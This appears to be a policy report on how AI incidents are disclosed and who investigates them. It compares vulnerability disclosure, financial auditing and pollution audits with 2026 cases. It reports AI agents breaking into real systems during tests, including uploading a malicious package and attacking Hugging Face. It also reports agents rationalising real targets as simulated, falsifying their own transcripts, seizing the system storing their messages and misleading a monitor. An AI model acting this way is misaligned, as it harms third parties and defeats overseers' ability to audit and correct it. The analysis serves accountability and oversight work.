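Companies don't always meet reporting deadlines. *Drug Manufacturers' Delayed Disclosure of Serious and Unexpected Adverse Events* (Ma, Marinovic and Karaca-Mandic, 2015) found that manufacturers had sent about a tenth of their reports of these events to the FDA late. Reports involving a patient's death were more likely to be late. Some of those cases may have been harder to document, so the pattern doesn't prove that companies were hiding deaths. The delays could be detected only because the reports included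 the date the company received the information, so AI incident reports should include that date too.

Doctors and patients can also report directly to the FDA, so a manufacturer can't keep a side effect from the agency just by classifying it as minor. The Nightingale researchers did something similar for AI when they published the wiki posts. But a patient knows which drug they took, while the owner of a hacked server may not know that an AI agent was involved, let alone whose it was.

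### Why software flaws have disclosure deadlines

Security researchers had to set their own deadlines for disclosing flaws. When they reported flaws privately, some vendors ignored them for months or threatened to sue. Some researchers responded by publishing everything immediately, which forced vendors to act but also showed attackers how to exploit the flaws. Coordinated disclosure is a compromise in which the researcher reports a flaw privately, then publishes it after a fix or a deadline, whichever comes first. The CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University adopted a 45-day deadline in 2000.

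Google started Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in widely used software, in 2014 and gave vendors 90 days to fix each flaw before publishing the details. The team had found that vendors without a firm deadline could take more than six months. By early 2020 it reported that vendors were fixing nearly 98 percent of the flaws on time. Ninety days is long enough to write and test most patches and short enough that a vendor can't put the work off indefinitely, though the exact number has no scientific basis. Project Zero allows only seven days when attackers are already using a flaw, because secrecy then protects users much less.

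In 2025 Project Zero began announcing, within about a week of reporting a flaw, which vendor and product it concerned and when the disclosure deadline would expire, while keeping the technical details private. It wanted companies that build on the affected product to know that they would soon need to install a fix. An AI developer could similarly announce, soon after an incident, that it had occurred, which model was involved and when the developer would publish more.

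Researchers and vendors also need a shared way to identify each flaw. The CVE program authorizes several hundred organizations to assign its identifiers. Many are software vendors, and a vendor normally gets the first chance to decide whether a report about its own product deserves an identifier. Defenders' scanning tools and patching schedules can easily miss a flaw that doesn't have one.

There are good reasons to let vendors do this. In 2023 somebody obtained a CVE for an old bug in curl, a program that transfers data over the internet, and the US government's vulnerability database rated it critical. curl's maintainers said it wasn't a security flaw. They then became an authority for assigning CVEs to curl, partly to prevent more false alarms. But a vendor can also understate a problem. In September 2023, Google assigned a CVE to a serious flaw in an image library and described it as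 a flaw in Chrome, although many other programs used the same library. Users of those programs could easily have concluded that the flaw didn't affect them.

A researcher who disagrees with a vendor's decision can appeal to the organization that supervises that vendor within the program. The nonprofit MITRE and the US government's Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency are the top-level authorities above that organization, and they can require a correction. The program can also mark a record as disputed. The process can be slow, and its administrators have ties to the US government, but the vendor doesn't make the final decision about its own product.

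AI incidents have no equivalent arrangement. The AI Incident Database, a nonprofit project, numbers incidents but relies heavily on news reports, and developers don't have to respond to its entries. A shared identifier would have helped in September, when OpenAI, the Nightingale researchers and the press gave different counts of the wiki posts. Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI agents hijacked a German wiki for two months, researchers say*, reported more than 15,000 edits, while Constantin reported roughly 18,000 posts. A reader could have thought these figures described separate episodes. If the developer refuses to assign an identifier, someone else should assign it.

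### How the US government decides whether to keep a flaw secret

Most vendors eventually want to fix flaws in their products, but a government may want to leave them unfixed. The US National Security Agency (NSA) breaks into foreign computers to gather intelligence and also helps protect American systems. If it finds a flaw in Windows, it can tell Microsoft or use the flaw for spying. The government makes that choice through the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, which is the closest parallel to an AI developer deciding who learns about the flaws it finds.

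In 2017, the White House published rules for deciding whether to disclose previously unknown flaws that government agencies discover. The review board has representatives from ten departments and agencies, including Defense, Homeland Security, Commerce, Treasury, State and the CIA. The NSA serves as its secretariat. An agency that discovers a flaw submits it, and other agencies with an interest join the discussion. They weigh how widely people use the product, how likely others are to find the flaw, how much damage it could do, and what the government would lose by disclosing it. If they can't reach consensus, they decide by majority vote. A losing agency can appeal through the National Security Council. Each year, the board reconsiders the flaws it has kept secret.

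The board includes agencies that don't spy, which is an advantage over leaving the decision to the NSA. Commerce can speak for American companies and Treasury for banks. But nobody on it represents foreign users or the public, and agreements with foreign partners or contractors keep some flaws from reaching it. The rules require annual reporting, but the public has learned little. According to a summary released in 2025, the government disclosed 39 flaws in fiscal year 2023, ten of which it had first considered in earlier years. The summary didn't include the number kept secret, so outsiders couldn't calculate the share disclosed.

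EternalBlue shows what can go wrong. The NSA developed this exploit for a flaw in Windows file sharing and used it for more than five years, according to a 2017 *Washington Post* report. After a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers obtained the agency's tools, the NSA warned Microsoft, which released a patch on March 14, 2017. The group published EternalBlue a month later. The WannaCry attack, which the US and British governments blamed on North Korea, began on May 12. It used EternalBlue to spread to more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries, and British hospitals cancelled thousands of appointments.

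WannaCry's victims had been able to install the patch for 59 days before the attack, so the case is not the simple argument against keeping flaws secret that it is sometimes made out to be. If the NSA had told Microsoft about the flaw five years earlier, victims would have had much longer to patch, though some would still have been running old or unpatched machines. The stronger lesson is that the NSA could not keep its own exploit secure. A developer that holds thousands of unpublished flaws faces the same risk, and must also protect the model that found them. It should decide whether to keep a flaw secret partly by considering what would happen if someone stole the information tomorrow.

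AI developers have different incentives from the NSA, since nothing suggests that Anthropic or OpenAI wants to leave flaws unfixed in order to attack anyone. But they sell to governments, some of which would like certain flaws to stay unfixed, which creates a conflict of interest.

### The cryptography findings of December 2026

In late 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI faced an especially difficult decision about disclosure. While testing unreleased models, each had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. In a joint statement published on December 5, the companies said they had promptly reported the weaknesses to the US government and consulted it closely on what to disclose and when (Anthropic, 2026). They also said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public and did not affect the newer US standards for post-quantum cryptography,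 which are designed to withstand quantum computers. They did not name any affected algorithm, and they withheld their methods and the exact dates of discovery.

The case for withholding the details is strong. Microsoft can patch Windows in weeks, but cryptography with a mathematical weakness has to be replaced, which often takes banks, governments and device makers years. Both companies have moved their own switch forward to the first half of 2027. A 90-day deadline would therefore have expired long before most users were safe. A capable rival could also work out where to look from the name of an algorithm alone, and two laboratories have already shown that AI can find such weaknesses.

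If two companies made such discoveries separately, a third laboratory or a foreign intelligence agency may do the same, which also weakens the case for secrecy. The joint statement warns that American laboratories are not the only ones doing research. Keeping the details secret gives defenders time, but nobody knows how much, and they can't use it well if they don't know which systems are affected. A hospital that can afford to replace only one system this year has to guess which one matters most.

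The government's own warnings didn't make the choice easier. The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always Existed* (2026) compares two notices from December 2. Three federal bodies, including the NSA, found no immediate and widespread threat, while a separate NSA notice described "a significant threat to cryptographic systems protecting sensitive information." Both can be true if an attack is serious but difficult to carry out, but neither notice gave readers enough information to tell. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) reports that the conflicting warnings unsettled markets before officials and the companies coordinated their statements.

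Telling the US government first had practical advantages. The government could check the findings, protect its most sensitive networks and warn many organizations more authoritatively than two companies could. Although its December 2 notices differed from one another, they also gave the public an assessment that didn't come from the developers.

But the US government includes the NSA, which gains intelligence when other countries' encryption fails. Governments also store encrypted messages in the hope of decrypting them later, and switching to new cryptography won't protect messages already copied. The NSA's public call for an immediate switch is evidence that it wants the weaknesses closed, at least on American systems, but it could still use them elsewhere in the meantime. Foreign users might reasonably have preferred that the companies tell several governments, or a small international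 group of cryptographers, at the same time.

Cryptographers have found ways to withhold some details while still disclosing what is affected. In February 2017 Google and the Dutch research institute CWI announced that they had broken SHA-1, an older method of making digital fingerprints for files. They named the algorithm, published two different files with the same fingerprint, and waited 90 days before releasing the code. Experts had advised against using SHA-1 for years, so naming it was less dangerous than naming a widely trusted algorithm would be. Anthropic and OpenAI may have been right not to follow that example yet.

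The companies had less reason to withhold every date without offering another way to check the timing. Exact dates might help rivals work out how capable the unreleased models are, but without them outsiders can't judge whether the companies reported "promptly". The companies could give the dates confidentially to the cryptographers who verify the findings. They could also publish a digital fingerprint of a sealed, dated report, using a method the weaknesses don't affect. The fingerprint would reveal nothing useful now but would let outsiders check later that nobody had rewritten the report.

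The companies should also say what would lead them to reveal more. They could agree to name the affected algorithms once operators of critical systems have switched, or sooner if someone else finds the weaknesses or starts using them. Outside cryptographers could review the decision every 90 days, but the end of a period wouldn't automatically trigger disclosure. The companies could still withhold a dangerous method, but they would have to give someone outside a current reason.

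## Choosing and paying the investigator

After a developer acknowledges an incident, someone has to establish what happened and why. In most of the 2026 cases, the developer either did this itself or chose who did. Almost anyone who can investigate well has some tie to a developer, because people learn how these models behave by building them, testing them or working with those who do. The choice is therefore mostly between investigators with different conflicts of interest.

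| Investigator | What it knows | What it stands to lose | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer | The model, its training, the full logs and the staff involved | Sales, legal defenses, reputation | Anthropic, on its models' break-ins |
| A security firm the developer hires | How intruders work and what traces they leave, but less about why a model acts | The client, and perhaps access to its models | CrowdStrike, for OpenAI |
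| An evaluator with other business from the developer | The test environment, often because it built it | Testing contracts, and money if its own setup was at fault | Irregular |
| A nonprofit that takes no fee | Model behavior at several companies | Future invitations, and donors' support | METR, for OpenAI and then Anthropic |
| An investigator assigned by a third party | Its specialty, but little about the developer's systems at first | Its place on the list, if someone checks its work | Pollution auditors in Gujarat, India |

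### Anthropic's two diagnoses

The fullest example of a developer investigating itself is Anthropic's inquiry into its models' break-ins during tests that were supposed to be offline. On July 30 Anthropic judged the first three incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure", a harness being the software that connects a model to its tools. By this account, people had mistakenly left the internet connected, and the models, which had been told it was off, mistook real companies for part of the exercise.

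In *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, published on August 31, 2026, Anthropic blamed both its own operations and the models' conduct. In September it withdrew its July interpretation and called the behavior misaligned. It now thought the models had been willing to do harm to finish a task and had explained away evidence that their surroundings were real.

Much of the new evidence concerned Claude Mythos 5, which had uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository from which most Python programmers install software. The model kept writing that it was in a simulation. To test whether that belief explained its actions, Anthropic restarted it from points partway through the incident and edited what it saw to make the targets look more obviously real. The model then acknowledged possible harm more often but mostly carried on, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous.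 When Anthropic showed separate copies of the model individual results from the incident without the preceding history, those copies were much more likely to recognize a real system.

Only the developer could have done this work so soon, because one of the models was for internal research and some of the analysis required examining activity inside the models. Anthropic also widened its search more than three thousandfold, to about 481 million transcripts, and reported a fourth break-in, from January. It replaced its fairly comfortable July conclusion with a damaging one when hardly anyone outside the company had the evidence to contradict it, which suggests that it cared about more than its reputation.

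But much of the evidence against Anthropic's July reading was already in its July post. Anthropic quoted Mythos 5's note that publishing the package on the real internet would be "NOT okay", and wrote that a human who went to the same lengths would probably have realized this was no longer an exercise. It still concluded that the models had believed, "arguably reasonably", that their targets were simulated. It was also encouraged that its most recent model stopped once it recognized a real target. When Anthropic reran that case for the September assessment, the model kept attacking most of the time, so the original stop may have been luck.

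Anthropic attributes the July mistake partly to its wish to disclose quickly. That is believable, and the model's written reasoning was evidently persuasive, since it also misled one of Anthropic's newer automated monitors in a later test. But haste can cause errors in either direction, and both of these judgments favored Anthropic. They also reached readers who may never have seen the correction. Robinson (2026), writing on August 10 for lawyers who handle electronic evidence, repeated the operational diagnosis and called the newest model's decision to stop "an important counterexample".

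The prospect of outside review seems to have helped. In August, while assembling transcripts for METR, Anthropic noticed a set of test runs with internet access that its first search had missed, including the fourth incident. Anthropic had announced in July that it was talking to METR about a review, so its staff wrote the September assessment expecting outsiders to check it. Nobody can tell how thoroughly the company would have investigated otherwise. A developer should investigate immediately and publish the events quickly, but withhold its explanation of why a model acted until someone else has had a chance to test it.

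### What a hired security firm adds

Companies that suffer a break-in commonly hire a security firm to work out what happened. After the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI hired CrowdStrike, which has far more experience with intrusions than any AI evaluator. OpenAI says CrowdStrike's job is to validate "key findings" and help identify changes that would reduce future risk.

Validating findings is a narrower job than investigating, because a firm can confirm every one of its client's conclusions without learning what the client left out. Where OpenAI introduces CrowdStrike's role, it doesn't explain which findings the firm checked or whether the firm questioned any. CrowdStrike's name makes OpenAI's report more believable, but without those details a reader can't judge by how much.

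Advising on repairs gives the firm a further interest, because it will have helped design any repairs that fail. CrowdStrike was also a founding partner of Project Glasswing, and like other large security companies it needs the best models to keep its products competitive. A developer that controls access to those models therefore has some influence over a security firm, even if the fee is modest. Nothing suggests that CrowdStrike was lenient with OpenAI, but a developer could avoid the question by hiring one firm to check the findings and another to advise on repairs. The first firm could then publish a short signed statement of what it examined.

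### When the investigator built the test

Irregular had a more serious conflict of interest, because it was investigating a failure of its own systems. The Tel Aviv company builds simulated networks in which developers test their models' hacking skills. According to Robinson, it raised $80 million in September 2025 at a reported valuation of $450 million, and its clients include OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. Anthropic's incidents, and one each at OpenAI and Meta, happened in Irregular's environments. In each case, a model could reach the internet when it shouldn't have been able to.

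Irregular was in a position to know how many of its clients had the same problem, which none of them could see alone. Anthropic told Irregular about its incidents on July 27, and two days later Irregular told OpenAI about one involving OpenAI's models. OpenAI's public account of August 4, *Third-party cyber evaluations involving OpenAI models* (2026), relied on Irregular's investigation for some of the main facts, including that Irregular had found no damage beyond the affected website's own data. OpenAI was therefore passing on a supplier's assessment of the supplier's own failure. Martin reported in *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more* (2026) that on August 7 Irregular declined to say whether any other clients had the same problem.

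Irregular wrote in *Addressing Recent Incidents* that it had waited for all the relevant customers to comment publicly before publishing its report, out of respect for their processes. This is normal courtesy for a supplier, and its contracts may have required it, but it is bad practice for an investigator. It let the clients give the public their version first, and one slow client could have delayed the findings for everyone.

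The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, had trouble with its own tests in the same weeks. It told OpenAI on August 3 that models had acted outside the limits of an evaluation, and it published an account the next day. It said it may have erred by never telling the agents how they could use the internet. The institute was also investigating itself, but it had no paying clients to wait for.

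Irregular admitted that its staff had made up a company name without noticing that it matched a real website. But it concluded that the incident showed nothing notable about any model's capabilities or behavior, because the site was so poorly protected that most leading models could have broken in. Weak protection is a good reason not to be impressed by a model's skill, though it has little bearing on whether the model behaved well. A model that attacks a company it recognizes as real is behaving badly, however easy the attack is. Anthropic later examined the same incident and called its model's conduct reckless.

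Irregular also traced the problem to a single evaluation scenario, although Anthropic had described three incidents, each in a different scenario. Irregular was probably writing mainly about one incident, but someone who read only its account would likely think that less had gone wrong.

Some questions were awkward for both Irregular and its clients. Irregular says developers usually want results within 48 to 72 hours, from at least thousands of simulations. An outsider would ask whether those deadlines contributed to the mistake. The developers set the deadlines and Irregular accepted them, so neither has much reason to ask. Robinson notes that their contracts aren't public, so outsiders can't tell how much Irregular might owe if it concluded that it was responsible. A company in this position should preserve its logs and let its engineers be interviewed, but someone else should investigate.

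### METR and the cost of working unpaid

METR avoids the commercial problem by taking no money from AI companies, so a developer can't threaten to withhold a fee. It does accept free use of their models. Its funding comes from donations and a small contract with the European AI Office. It refuses donations made or directed by employees of leading AI developers.

OpenAI can still decline to invite METR back. METR wrote that its work depends on "strong working relationships with companies", which helps explain why the prospect of future investigations influenced its report on OpenAI. Brundage and colleagues describe the same pressure across the field. Developers take part voluntarily, so an evaluator that publishes something damaging may lose access to the next model, which could be worse than losing a fee for an organization that exists to study these models.

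Gyges argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (2026) that the ties are also personal. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research center with some of those employees. Gyges thinks an accountant with comparable ties would have to step aside. Gyges wrote the essay in response to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who had compared evaluators working inside AI companies to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. Gyges objects that METR has too few staff for that role and that Anthropic could revoke any authority it has.

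Six METR employees were working in Anthropic's offices on company equipment by October, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). They will learn far more there than METR's team could in six days at OpenAI, but they may also find it harder to accuse people they work alongside. Bank supervisors have the same problem, but they answer to an agency that the bank can't dismiss.

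Other critics suspect evaluators of the opposite bias. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that critics have attacked some evaluators for their close ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to direct donations where they do the most good and has long funded work on catastrophic AI risk. Donors who fear AI might lose interest in an evaluator that kept finding nothing wrong. This bias and the wish to stay on good terms with developers won't necessarily cancel out, since the first could affect which dangers METR looks for and the second how it words its conclusions.

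There is also a good case for paying evaluators. Apollo Research's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) argues that they should get fair compensation and that the field should model itself on larger, established industries. Relying on donations has kept the field small. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues put METR's staff at 21 to 50 people and estimated that only a few hundred people worked full-time at organizations specializing in frontier AI safety evaluation. A serious incident can occupy several evaluators for weeks. If someone else can handle the developer's money, it seems odd for charities to pay for that work when the developer has far more money.

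### What happens when someone else pays

Even when the fee is fixed in advance, an investigator can lose money by writing a harsh report if it hopes for more work from the developer. Suppose, using invented figures, that a firm charges $500,000 for an investigation and would make another $3 million in profit from the same developer if the relationship continued. If a harsh report lowers the chance of that from 80 to 50 percent, it reduces the firm's expected profit by 0.30 × $3 million, or $900,000, which is more than the entire fee. If someone other than the developer assigned each job at random among six firms, the firm would have a one in six chance of getting the next job whatever it wrote.

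The best evidence that this matters comes from a randomized trial in the Indian state of Gujarat, where industrial plants had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution. Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan (2013) describe it in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*. The trial covered 473 plants over two years. About half kept choosing and paying their own auditors. For the others, the researchers and the state regulator changed several things at once:

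- They assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a fixed fee, high enough to cover the cost of taking real measurements.
- Other technicians returned to a random sample of plants to repeat the measurements.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7 percent of plants exceeded the limit for particle emissions, but independent measurements showed that 59 percent did. Many of the reported readings fell just below the limit. Auditors working under the new rules were 80 percent less likely to pass a reading that broke the limit. This difference held when the researchers compared the same auditors' work under both systems, so the new rules had not simply attracted more honest people. The plants responded with a modest average reduction in pollution of about 0.2 standard deviations,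 which came mostly from the worst polluters.

Because the changes were introduced together, the trial can't show how much any one of them would have achieved alone. The repeat measurements may have mattered as much as the source of the fee. They would also be harder to copy in an AI investigation, since no instrument can measure a model's motives. But a second team could check some of Anthropic's September findings by recounting the break-ins in a sample of transcripts, or by rerunning a model from the same point to see whether it does the same thing.

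Bond ratings provide evidence from a richer industry, in which the raters had valuable reputations to protect. In 1970, Moody's began charging the companies that issue bonds, while Standard & Poor's charged investors until 1974. Jiang, Stanford and Xie (2012), in *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?*, compared both agencies' ratings of nearly 800 bonds issued between 1971 and 1978. While investors were paying Standard & Poor's, it gave lower ratings than Moody's. After it started charging issuers, its ratings rose and the difference disappeared.

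This was not an experiment, and the higher ratings weren't necessarily wrong. Standard & Poor's might have been too strict before, or issuers might have told it more once they were clients. But its ratings rose only for bonds that promised higher fees or had weaker credit, where a conflict of interest should have the most effect. So a good reputation didn't fully protect the agency's judgment, and it may not fully protect an AI investigator's either.

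### Why disclosing a conflict can backfire

Disclosure is the cheapest remedy, and METR has been unusually frank about its own conflicts of interest. *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2005) reports an experiment on how disclosure affects advice. Students estimated the value of the coins in several jars that they saw only briefly and from a distance. Advisers who had examined the jars up close suggested a figure. Some advisers earned more when the student's estimate was accurate, and others when it was high. In one group, the students knew their adviser would profit from a high estimate.

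| What the adviser was paid for | Average advice | Average estimate |
|---|---|---|
| An accurate estimate | About $16 | About $14 |
| A high estimate, with the student unaware | About $20 | About $17 |
| A high estimate, with the student aware | About $24 | About $18 |

Students who knew about the conflict discounted the advice more, by about $6 instead of $3. But their advisers had raised the advice by about $4, so these students ended up with worse estimates than students who did not know about it. Advisers may have exaggerated because they expected students to discount the advice. They may also have felt freer to mislead people who had been warned.

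The advisers were anonymous and had no reputation to lose, which makes them a poor model for METR or CrowdStrike. The students' difficulty is more relevant. They knew that any bias would push the figure upward, but a reader who learns that METR worried about future invitations can't tell which sentences it softened. Disclosure is more useful to someone who can act on it, such as a board committee that can appoint a different investigator, so it should come before the work starts as well as in the final report.

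### What changed after Enron

Financial auditors have long faced this problem, because the companies they audit pay them. The energy company Enron collapsed in December 2001 after concealing its debts. Its auditor, Arthur Andersen, had earned about $25 million from auditing Enron in 2000 and about $27 million from other work for it. Andersen's staff had shredded Enron documents as federal investigators began looking into the company. In 2002 Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which still let companies pay their auditors but changed most of the conditions under which they did so.

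| Rule since 2002 | Problem it addresses | How well it would suit AI incidents |
|---|---|---|
| An auditor can't sell the same client many kinds of consulting | Going easy on an audit to protect a larger contract | Well. It mostly requires developers to hire separate firms. |
| A committee of independent directors hires and oversees the auditor | Executives choosing who checks them | Well, if the directors are truly independent |
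| The lead audit partner changes every five years | Growing too close to a client | Partly. Individuals can rotate more easily than firms. |
| An audit firm must wait a year if a member of its audit team becomes a top executive at the client | Going easy on a future employer | Partly. Long waits would exclude many of the few experts. |
| An outside body inspects auditors' work | Careless or biased audits that nobody notices | Well, but someone has to create the body |

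AI companies' boards could hire the investigator. A committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversaw OpenAI's review of the July incident, though the foundation owns a large part of the company. Anthropic has a trust whose members hold no shares and help choose the company's directors. People in that position could choose the investigator, and they would have less at stake than the executives.

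The outside inspector is the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which is funded by fees on public companies and securities brokers and inspects the largest audit firms every year. In 39 percent of the audits it reviewed in 2024, the auditor had not gathered enough evidence to support its opinion, down from 46 percent in 2023. At the four largest US firms, the figure was 20 percent, down from 26. These rates overstate the problem because the board picks many risky audits, and a company's accounts can be correct even when the audit was poor. Still, two decades of strict independence rules haven't guaranteed thorough audits.

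Inspections appear to help. Some foreign governments refused to let the PCAOB inspect auditors on their territory. *Does PCAOB Inspection Access Improve Audit Quality?* (Lamoreaux 2016) compares those auditors with foreign auditors the board could inspect. The auditors open to inspection warned more often that a client might fail, and they reported more weaknesses in clients' financial controls. The countries differed in other ways, but the finding fits the Gujarat results, where auditors also knew that someone might repeat their measurements.

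Inspectors can have conflicts of interest too. In the years before 2018, current and former PCAOB employees helped people at KPMG obtain confidential lists of the audits that the PCAOB planned to inspect. Some of those employees had gone to work for KPMG or hoped to. KPMG staff used the lists to improve their files before the inspectors arrived. In 2019, the firm paid $50 million to settle charges that included this scheme and cheating on internal exams. An inspector of AI developers would probably have to recruit from an even smaller group, many of whom could earn much more at a developer.

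### Rules that suit a small field

Brundage and colleagues propose independence rules for AI auditors that borrow heavily from finance. Auditors would have no direct financial stake in the company, and their pay would not depend on their findings. They would keep audits separate from consulting and avoid relying on one client for much of their revenue. People would have to wait before moving between auditors and developers. Public registers would list financial and advisory ties.

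The limit on the share of revenue from one client would be difficult to apply. Other fields often set it at 10 or 15 percent, and Brundage and colleagues suspect that AI may need a higher figure. An audit firm working for five leading developers would have to earn at least a quarter of its revenue elsewhere under a 15 percent limit, and at least half under a 10 percent limit. A large accounting or security company could do that easily, but a small specialist, which may understand the models better, could not. A higher limit that falls over time would give specialists a chance to grow.

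Many experts also have a conflict of interest because they hold stock in developers they used to work for, and they may be unable to sell it at short notice if the developer is privately owned. Brundage and colleagues would bar anyone with a direct stake from leading an audit but let them contribute if they disclose it. Likewise, a recent employee could do a specific technical task as a subcontractor. This is a reasonable compromise for an incident. A former OpenAI engineer might explain in an hour how the company's test servers work, while people who haven't worked there decide what to conclude. The lead investigator should sign the report, so that a former employee can't run the inquiry under someone else's name.

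Brundage and colleagues list several alternative sources of payment, including insurers, a fund administered by a regulator, business customers in high-risk industries, and a levy on the industry. They see particular promise in insurers because insurers want to know how large a risk is. That argument is stronger for routine audits than for incidents. After an incident, an insurer may be able to refuse a claim if the investigator finds that the developer was reckless, so it has a financial interest in that finding. Brundage and colleagues don't recommend a particular model because there is little evidence on how well the alternatives work, but they wanted to see progress by the end of 2026.

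A levy on developers looks like the best way to fund incident investigations. A rate of 0.01% would raise $1 million for every $10 billion of their revenue, which would pay for a few investigations a year. An administrator would hold the money and keep a list of qualified teams. When an incident met a published threshold, the administrator would remove any team that had built the test, advised on the system or recently worked for the developer, then draw one at random from the rest. The developer could object to a team for a stated reason, such as current work for a rival, but couldn't choose the replacement.

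The AI Evaluator Forum, which eight organizations founded in December 2025 to set common standards, could help compile the list. Its members shouldn't run the draw, since several would be candidates. A public agency or an independent trustee could do it instead. The list would be short for some kinds of incident, but even if only three teams remained after exclusions, the draw would still prevent the developer from choosing the friendliest one.

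Random assignment wouldn't remove the developer's leverage over a team that also needs the developer's models for research. METR would have the same reason to worry about whether the developer would invite it back even if the fund had assigned it the case. Developers that join the scheme should therefore have to give every team on the list the same research access for a fixed period, perhaps two years, whatever the team publishes.

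## Setting the scope, the evidence and the tools

A developer and an investigator who agree to work together still have to settle which questions the investigator may ask, which records it will get and how it will analyze them. These terms can limit a report as much as a conflict of interest can. METR and Redwood Research's investigation of the Hugging Face attack is the best case to study, because METR published the main terms and described how they changed from one visit to the next.

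### What OpenAI and METR agreed

They reached their agreement on July 29, eight days after OpenAI acknowledged that its models had attacked Hugging Face. METR sent Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra, and Redwood's Ryan Greenblatt joined them as a contractor. The three would spend two days in OpenAI's offices and try to answer seven questions:

1. Which models took part, and had OpenAI deployed them internally or only tested them?
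2. What instructions did the agents have?
3. What did the agents do, and in what order?
4. How did they reason, and how did their reasoning change?
5. Did they take active steps to conceal what they were doing?
6. Did they work together, and how?
7. Did the design of the ExploitGym test contribute to their behavior?

METR had some influence over this list. A day earlier it had published ideas for investigating how models behave in an incident, and the first six questions resemble ones it proposed. OpenAI asked for the seventh. But the agreement left out three of METR's topics: whether the behavior was part of a broader pattern, whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, and how training had produced the behavior. It also excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the security damage, the quality of OpenAI's own investigation and its plans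 for repairs.

The seventh question was worth asking because an estimated 30 to 40 percent of ExploitGym's target programs can't be exploited through the flaw the agent is supposed to use, and an agent with an impossible task has good reason to look for a way to cheat. The team could examine how the test had contributed, but not how OpenAI's training had. One researcher mentioned that OpenAI had trained the agents to collaborate in certain cases, which might explain why they took requests from one another, but the team couldn't pursue this. Readers therefore learned more about the flaws in the benchmark, which several institutions built, than about those in OpenAI's training.

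### What the dates left out

OpenAI set the period in scope as June 26 to July 13. It said that a model first gained administrator control of the shared software service on June 26, and that the last meaningful attack on Hugging Face took place on July 13. The team's analysis and Hugging Face's account supported the end date. The team could not confirm the start date, because that would have meant looking for takeovers before June 26. Nearly all the evidence the team read came from July 7 or later.

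These dates work for describing the attack, but not for explaining why the agents behaved as they did. They exclude the message boards agents used in May, the posts on the German wiki and the Medicare break-in, which OpenAI had recorded before the team's last visit. Nothing suggests that OpenAI chose June 26 to keep these episodes out. But if the agreement had included METR's question about a broader pattern, OpenAI would have had to decide whether to tell the team about them.

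The end date also made it harder for the team to check its evidence. OpenAI copied the agents' message board on July 20, but by July 19 agents had gained control of the system that stored it, so they could have edited or deleted messages first. METR thinks this is unlikely, partly because the attempts it saw had failed, but it had no transcripts from the last few days and so did not check. A developer should let investigators look outside the agreed dates to check evidence from within them, even if the investigators report nothing else they find there.

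It made sense to start with a narrow scope because OpenAI was still investigating, the team was small, and covering two months in a two-day visit would have produced a shallow report. A second investigation could have covered the rest. Alternatively, a rule could have automatically extended the scope during the work to any other event in which the team found signs of the same models or methods, and given OpenAI a week to provide the records.

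### How the return visits changed the findings

OpenAI first gave the team about 80 transcripts, each a record of one agent's actions and written reasoning, and part of the message board. When the team asked for more, OpenAI added about 200 transcripts and a full copy of the board, but the copy arrived late on the final day. The team wrote in its first report that it could not draw confident conclusions.

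| | July 29–31 | August 5–6 | August 15–16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transcripts available | About 80, then about 285 | About 285 | About 1,300 |
| How OpenAI chose them | Signs of the break-in, such as mentions of Hugging Face's systems | The same | A simple search for agents that used the main message board |
| Share of relevant activity covered | Unknown | About 30% | Just over 90% |
| What the team could establish | Little with confidence | The main kinds of message, and how agents reasoned about ethics | The order of events, the large joint projects, and falsified records |

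The team doubted that the early transcripts were representative. They had been chosen for signs of a break-in, which is a sensible way to reconstruct one but over-represents attackers. About 58 percent of the agents on the board joined the attack, and anyone who had seen only the early set would probably have guessed a higher figure.

On August 3 the team proposed a much broader set of data, but offered to continue with what it had if it could describe the gaps. OpenAI chose the second option because assembling the rest would take much more time. During the second visit, the team drew 100 messages at random from the board and tried to find the agent that wrote each one. Fifteen were about the Hugging Face attack, and the team traced only three of those to an author. OpenAI repeated the test on about 300 such messages and traced 25 percent. It estimated the true coverage at roughly 30 percent,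 because the search had missed some authors.

OpenAI shared that result on August 12 and invited the team back to examine a more complete set of transcripts. When the team repeated the test on these, it found the exact action behind 93 of 100 messages and the probable author of another six.

This test took little effort, and OpenAI could check the result. Arguing about whether OpenAI was being open enough would have been much less productive. Other investigators can use the same method whenever an incident leaves two separate records of the same events, such as messages and the transcripts of the agents that wrote them.

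After the second visit, the team was still very unsure how sophisticated the agents' coordination had been. With nearly complete transcripts, it could follow messages from writer to reader and reconstruct the projects that led to the attack. It also found that agents had falsified parts of at least 96 transcripts, about 7 percent of the total, in what looked like small experiments. An earlier search for deception had missed this. The report would have contained neither finding if the investigation had ended on July 31 as planned.

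The team could use the data only on OpenAI's premises and wrote much of the report elsewhere. In a few places, METR notes that it could not confirm a detail because it added the passage after leaving. Continued access until publication would have avoided these gaps.

### More evidence than three people can read

To read all 1,300 transcripts in six days, three people would each have had to read about 72 a day, or one about every eight minutes over a ten-hour day. But most of the transcripts arrived for the last two-day visit. To read the 1,196 in that final set, each person would have had to read about 199 a day, or one every three minutes. The board held another 70,000 messages and files.

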